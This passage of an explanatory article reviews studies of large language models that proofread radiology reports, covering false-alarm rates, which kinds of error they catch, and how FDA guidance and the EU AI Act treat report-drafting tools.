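If half of the reports had errors, the same program would be right 94% of the time. Researchers often test proofreaders on collections with far more errors than a hospital would have, so the PPV in those tests can be much higher than it would be in practice. In *RadCoT*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recalculated the PPV for more realistic error rates because three-quarters of their test reports contained errors. At an assumed sensitivity of 75% and specificity of 91%, the PPV was 14.5% if 2% of reports had errors and 30.5% if 5% did.

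A radiologist who finds that two out of three flags are wrong may start to dismiss flags without reading them. A radiologist may also take the lack of a flag as reassurance and check the other 1,852 reports less carefully, although nine of them contain an error in this example.

### Conflicting results from proofreading programs

The share of flags that are right varies widely between tests on real reports. In *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports*, Sun, Teichman and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 to find missing or added negations, wrong sides, transcription mistakes and "interval change" errors. The last category covered altered measurements and other details as well as unsupported claims of change over time. On a test set in which about half of the reports had errors, the model found 64–76% of the errors of each type, and 83–91% of its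 flags were right (F1 scores of 0.75–0.83).

They then ran the model and GPT-4 on 55,339 real chest reports from a New York hospital and kept the 606 in which both models had found the same type of error. Two radiologists reviewed 200 of these. Although the models had agreed, both radiologists confirmed the error in only 99 reports, and just one did in another 64. The radiologists' disagreement about a third of the reports shows that it isn't always clear what counts as an error.

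Kim, Lee and colleagues, in *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*, tried to reduce the false alarms. They tested three versions of a proofreader on 1,000 reports from a public collection, none of which had been marked as erroneous. With a single prompt, OpenAI's o3 flagged about 190 reports, and 12 of the flags were right. The most elaborate version worked in three passes:

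1. A small, cheap model removes everything except the findings and the impression.
2. o3 lists possible errors.
3. In a separate prompt, o3 re-examines each one and discards false alarms.

This version flagged 88 reports, 14 of them correctly, which raised the positive predictive value from 6% to 16%. Nobody checked the reports that no version had flagged, so the number of missed errors is unknown. In a sample of the remaining false alarms, 53% were harmless differences in wording and 43% were discrepancies that the model had flagged without support.

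The 88 flags are also expensive to review. Kim and colleagues put a US radiologist's pay at $4.74 a minute, so at one minute per flag the review would cost about $417, or $30 for every real error. Running the models cost only $5.57, so a more expensive model would be worth using if it gave fewer false alarms.

The Kunming study had far better results. Wang and colleagues compared five models and chose Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, to check all 95,582 reports. It flagged 99% of the reports with errors, and 90% of its flags were right. It performed less well at a second hospital, but still well.

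Errors were more common in the Kunming reports, but that explains only part of the difference. By my calculation, Qwen3 wrongly flagged about 0.5% of the correct reports, while the three-pass system flagged about 7.5% of the reports without a confirmed error. The three-pass system found errors in only 1.4% of reports. If Qwen3 performed equally well on reports with that error rate, about seven in ten of its flags would still be right.

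Differences in the reports and in what counted as an error may account for much of the rest. The Kunming study counted typing mistakes and wrong numbering, which are easy to identify, and all its reports were in Chinese. A hospital that wants to use a proofreader should therefore test it on a few thousand of its own reports, without adding errors to them, and count the false alarms.

Wang and colleagues also gave 300 reports with errors to three radiologists, who had to find and classify the mistakes from the text alone. The radiologists correctly classified 45%, 53% and 67% of the errors, compared with 96% for Qwen3. They took about a minute per report, and Qwen3 took six seconds. An error put in the wrong category counted as missed, so the radiologists may have noticed more errors than they correctly classified. They also had no images, which a radiologist reviewing a draft would have to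 help them. The results still support the critics' view that people miss many errors in text even when looking for them.

### Why contradictions are easier to catch than faulty inferences

A proofreader can catch a contradiction by comparing two statements. "Patchy opacity at the right lung base" and "Right basal pneumonia" don't contradict each other, so a proofreader needs to know about the patient's recent surgery to object to the diagnosis.

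Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026) found the same contrast in *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*. They made four copies of each of 256 reports and put a different type of error in each copy. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 detected that a report contained an error, with the range across X-ray, CT and MRI reports.

| Type of error | Example | Detected |
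|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic inconsistency | "Progressive" cancer in the impression after stable findings | 71–89% |
| Inappropriate recommendation | An urgent CT scan after a normal result | 72–85% |
| Wrong anatomy | A lesion in the left frontal lobe instead of the right | 49–82% |
| Physiologically impossible finding | "Metal calcifications" in the brain | 34–48% |

The two types of error that GPT-4.1 detected most reliably usually conflict with something else in the report. No other sentence contradicts "metal calcifications", so detecting that error requires knowledge that they are impossible. Llama 3.3 detected 54% of all the errors, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4.1.

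The title's claim that the models "fail" is a little harsh. Some of the anatomical errors may have been impossible to detect, because a reader can't tell that a lesion is on the wrong side if the report mentions the side only once. But every report in the test contained an error, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 100%. For the same reason, the study can't show how many false alarms the models would raise. Both models were already old when the study came out, and newer ones are probably better at judging what is physiologically possible.

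RadCoT is a prompt meant to improve error detection by leading the model through six checks, which cover anatomy, measurements, consistency between sections, agreement between findings and impression, clinical completeness and terminology. The agreement check includes words such as "possible" and "suspicious for", so it could catch an impression that drops the uncertainty in the findings. Li and colleagues tested the prompt with seven models on 1,170 real errors. The average F1 score for errors of interpretation rose from 0.57 to 0.75, but the models still missed about a quarter of the complex interpretive errors. The missed errors tended to require knowledge of imaging criteria that were not in the report.

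The hospital in that study had recorded all 1,170 errors in its quality database, so somebody had already noticed them. The test is therefore weak evidence about mistakes that nobody notices, such as a plausible but wrong diagnosis.

Qwen3 correctly classified 94% of the "interpretive" errors in the 300 reports, but the Kunming study used that term to mean that the impression and the findings contradicted each other or that one of them left something out. "Right basal pneumonia" would probably have passed, because it matches the opacity in the findings. The model also received only the type of examination, the findings and the impression, so it could not have checked whether the patient had a fever. The three-pass system has the same problem because it deliberately removes the clinical history. This prevents some false alarms, but it also removes the evidence for or against "probable pneumonia".

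Proofreading programs therefore help most with contradictions and simple omissions, and least with plausible but unjustified diagnoses, which the radiologist is also likely to miss. A program that received the indication and prior studies could do better, but it might still share the drafting model's assumptions, as when one copy of Llama approved another copy's claim that opacities near metal coils "likely reflect atelectasis".

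### How the FDA treats drafting tools

In the United States, the rules for drafting tools depend largely on whether the software reads images. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but under a 2016 law, some software that supports clinical decisions does not count as a device. The FDA published new guidance on this exclusion on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January.

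Two of the law's four criteria matter most here. The software must not be intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026). It must also let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software (Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026).

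A tool that receives only the radiologist's text can meet the first of these criteria. One example in the guidance closely resembles impression drafting, with software that analyses a radiologist's findings and proposes a summary for the report, "including a specific diagnostic recommendation". Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* interprets this example as permitting impression generation. In *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, Carey reports that Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute said two use cases in the guidance reverse the FDA's 2022 position.

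"Permissible" could mean that such software is not a device, or that it is a device but the FDA has chosen not to enforce device requirements. The difference matters to vendors because the FDA could change its enforcement policy without a change in the law. An example in guidance is also not an approval of any particular product.

The American College of Radiology (ACR) notes that tools that read images remain under FDA oversight if they generate diagnostic recommendations. One such tool is First Read, which analyses chest radiographs and drafts report text. Its developer, Aidoc (2026), announced on 25 June that the FDA had given the tool Breakthrough Device Designation. The designation does not permit Aidoc to sell the tool. Mosaic Clinical Technologies (2026), whose Cognita model for chest radiographs had received the same designation by March, describes the designation as prioritised interaction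 with the FDA about clearance.

First Read has to detect imaging findings itself. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) describes it as generating draft text "from imaging findings", which could equally describe a system that is given the findings and writes the impression.

The FDA has good reason to treat image-reading tools more strictly, since they can miss a tumour or invent one, but a text-based tool can still misreport an opacity as pneumonia. The requirement for independent review concerns what the software is intended to allow, and doesn't show that radiologists carry out the review or that it catches errors. A radiologist can easily check "right basal opacity" against the findings, but "probable pneumonia" is hard to check unless the draft gives a reason, such as the patient's fever.

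In Bonn, the hospital's compliance department concluded that the European Union's AI Act made the hospital a "deployer" of the system, responsible for human oversight and staff training. Employees must complete a course before using the system. The works council, which represents staff, agreed to the system on condition that its use stayed voluntary and that the hospital did not collect usage statistics to monitor employees. This protects radiologists' privacy but could make it harder for the hospital to notice if someone signs every draft unchanged.
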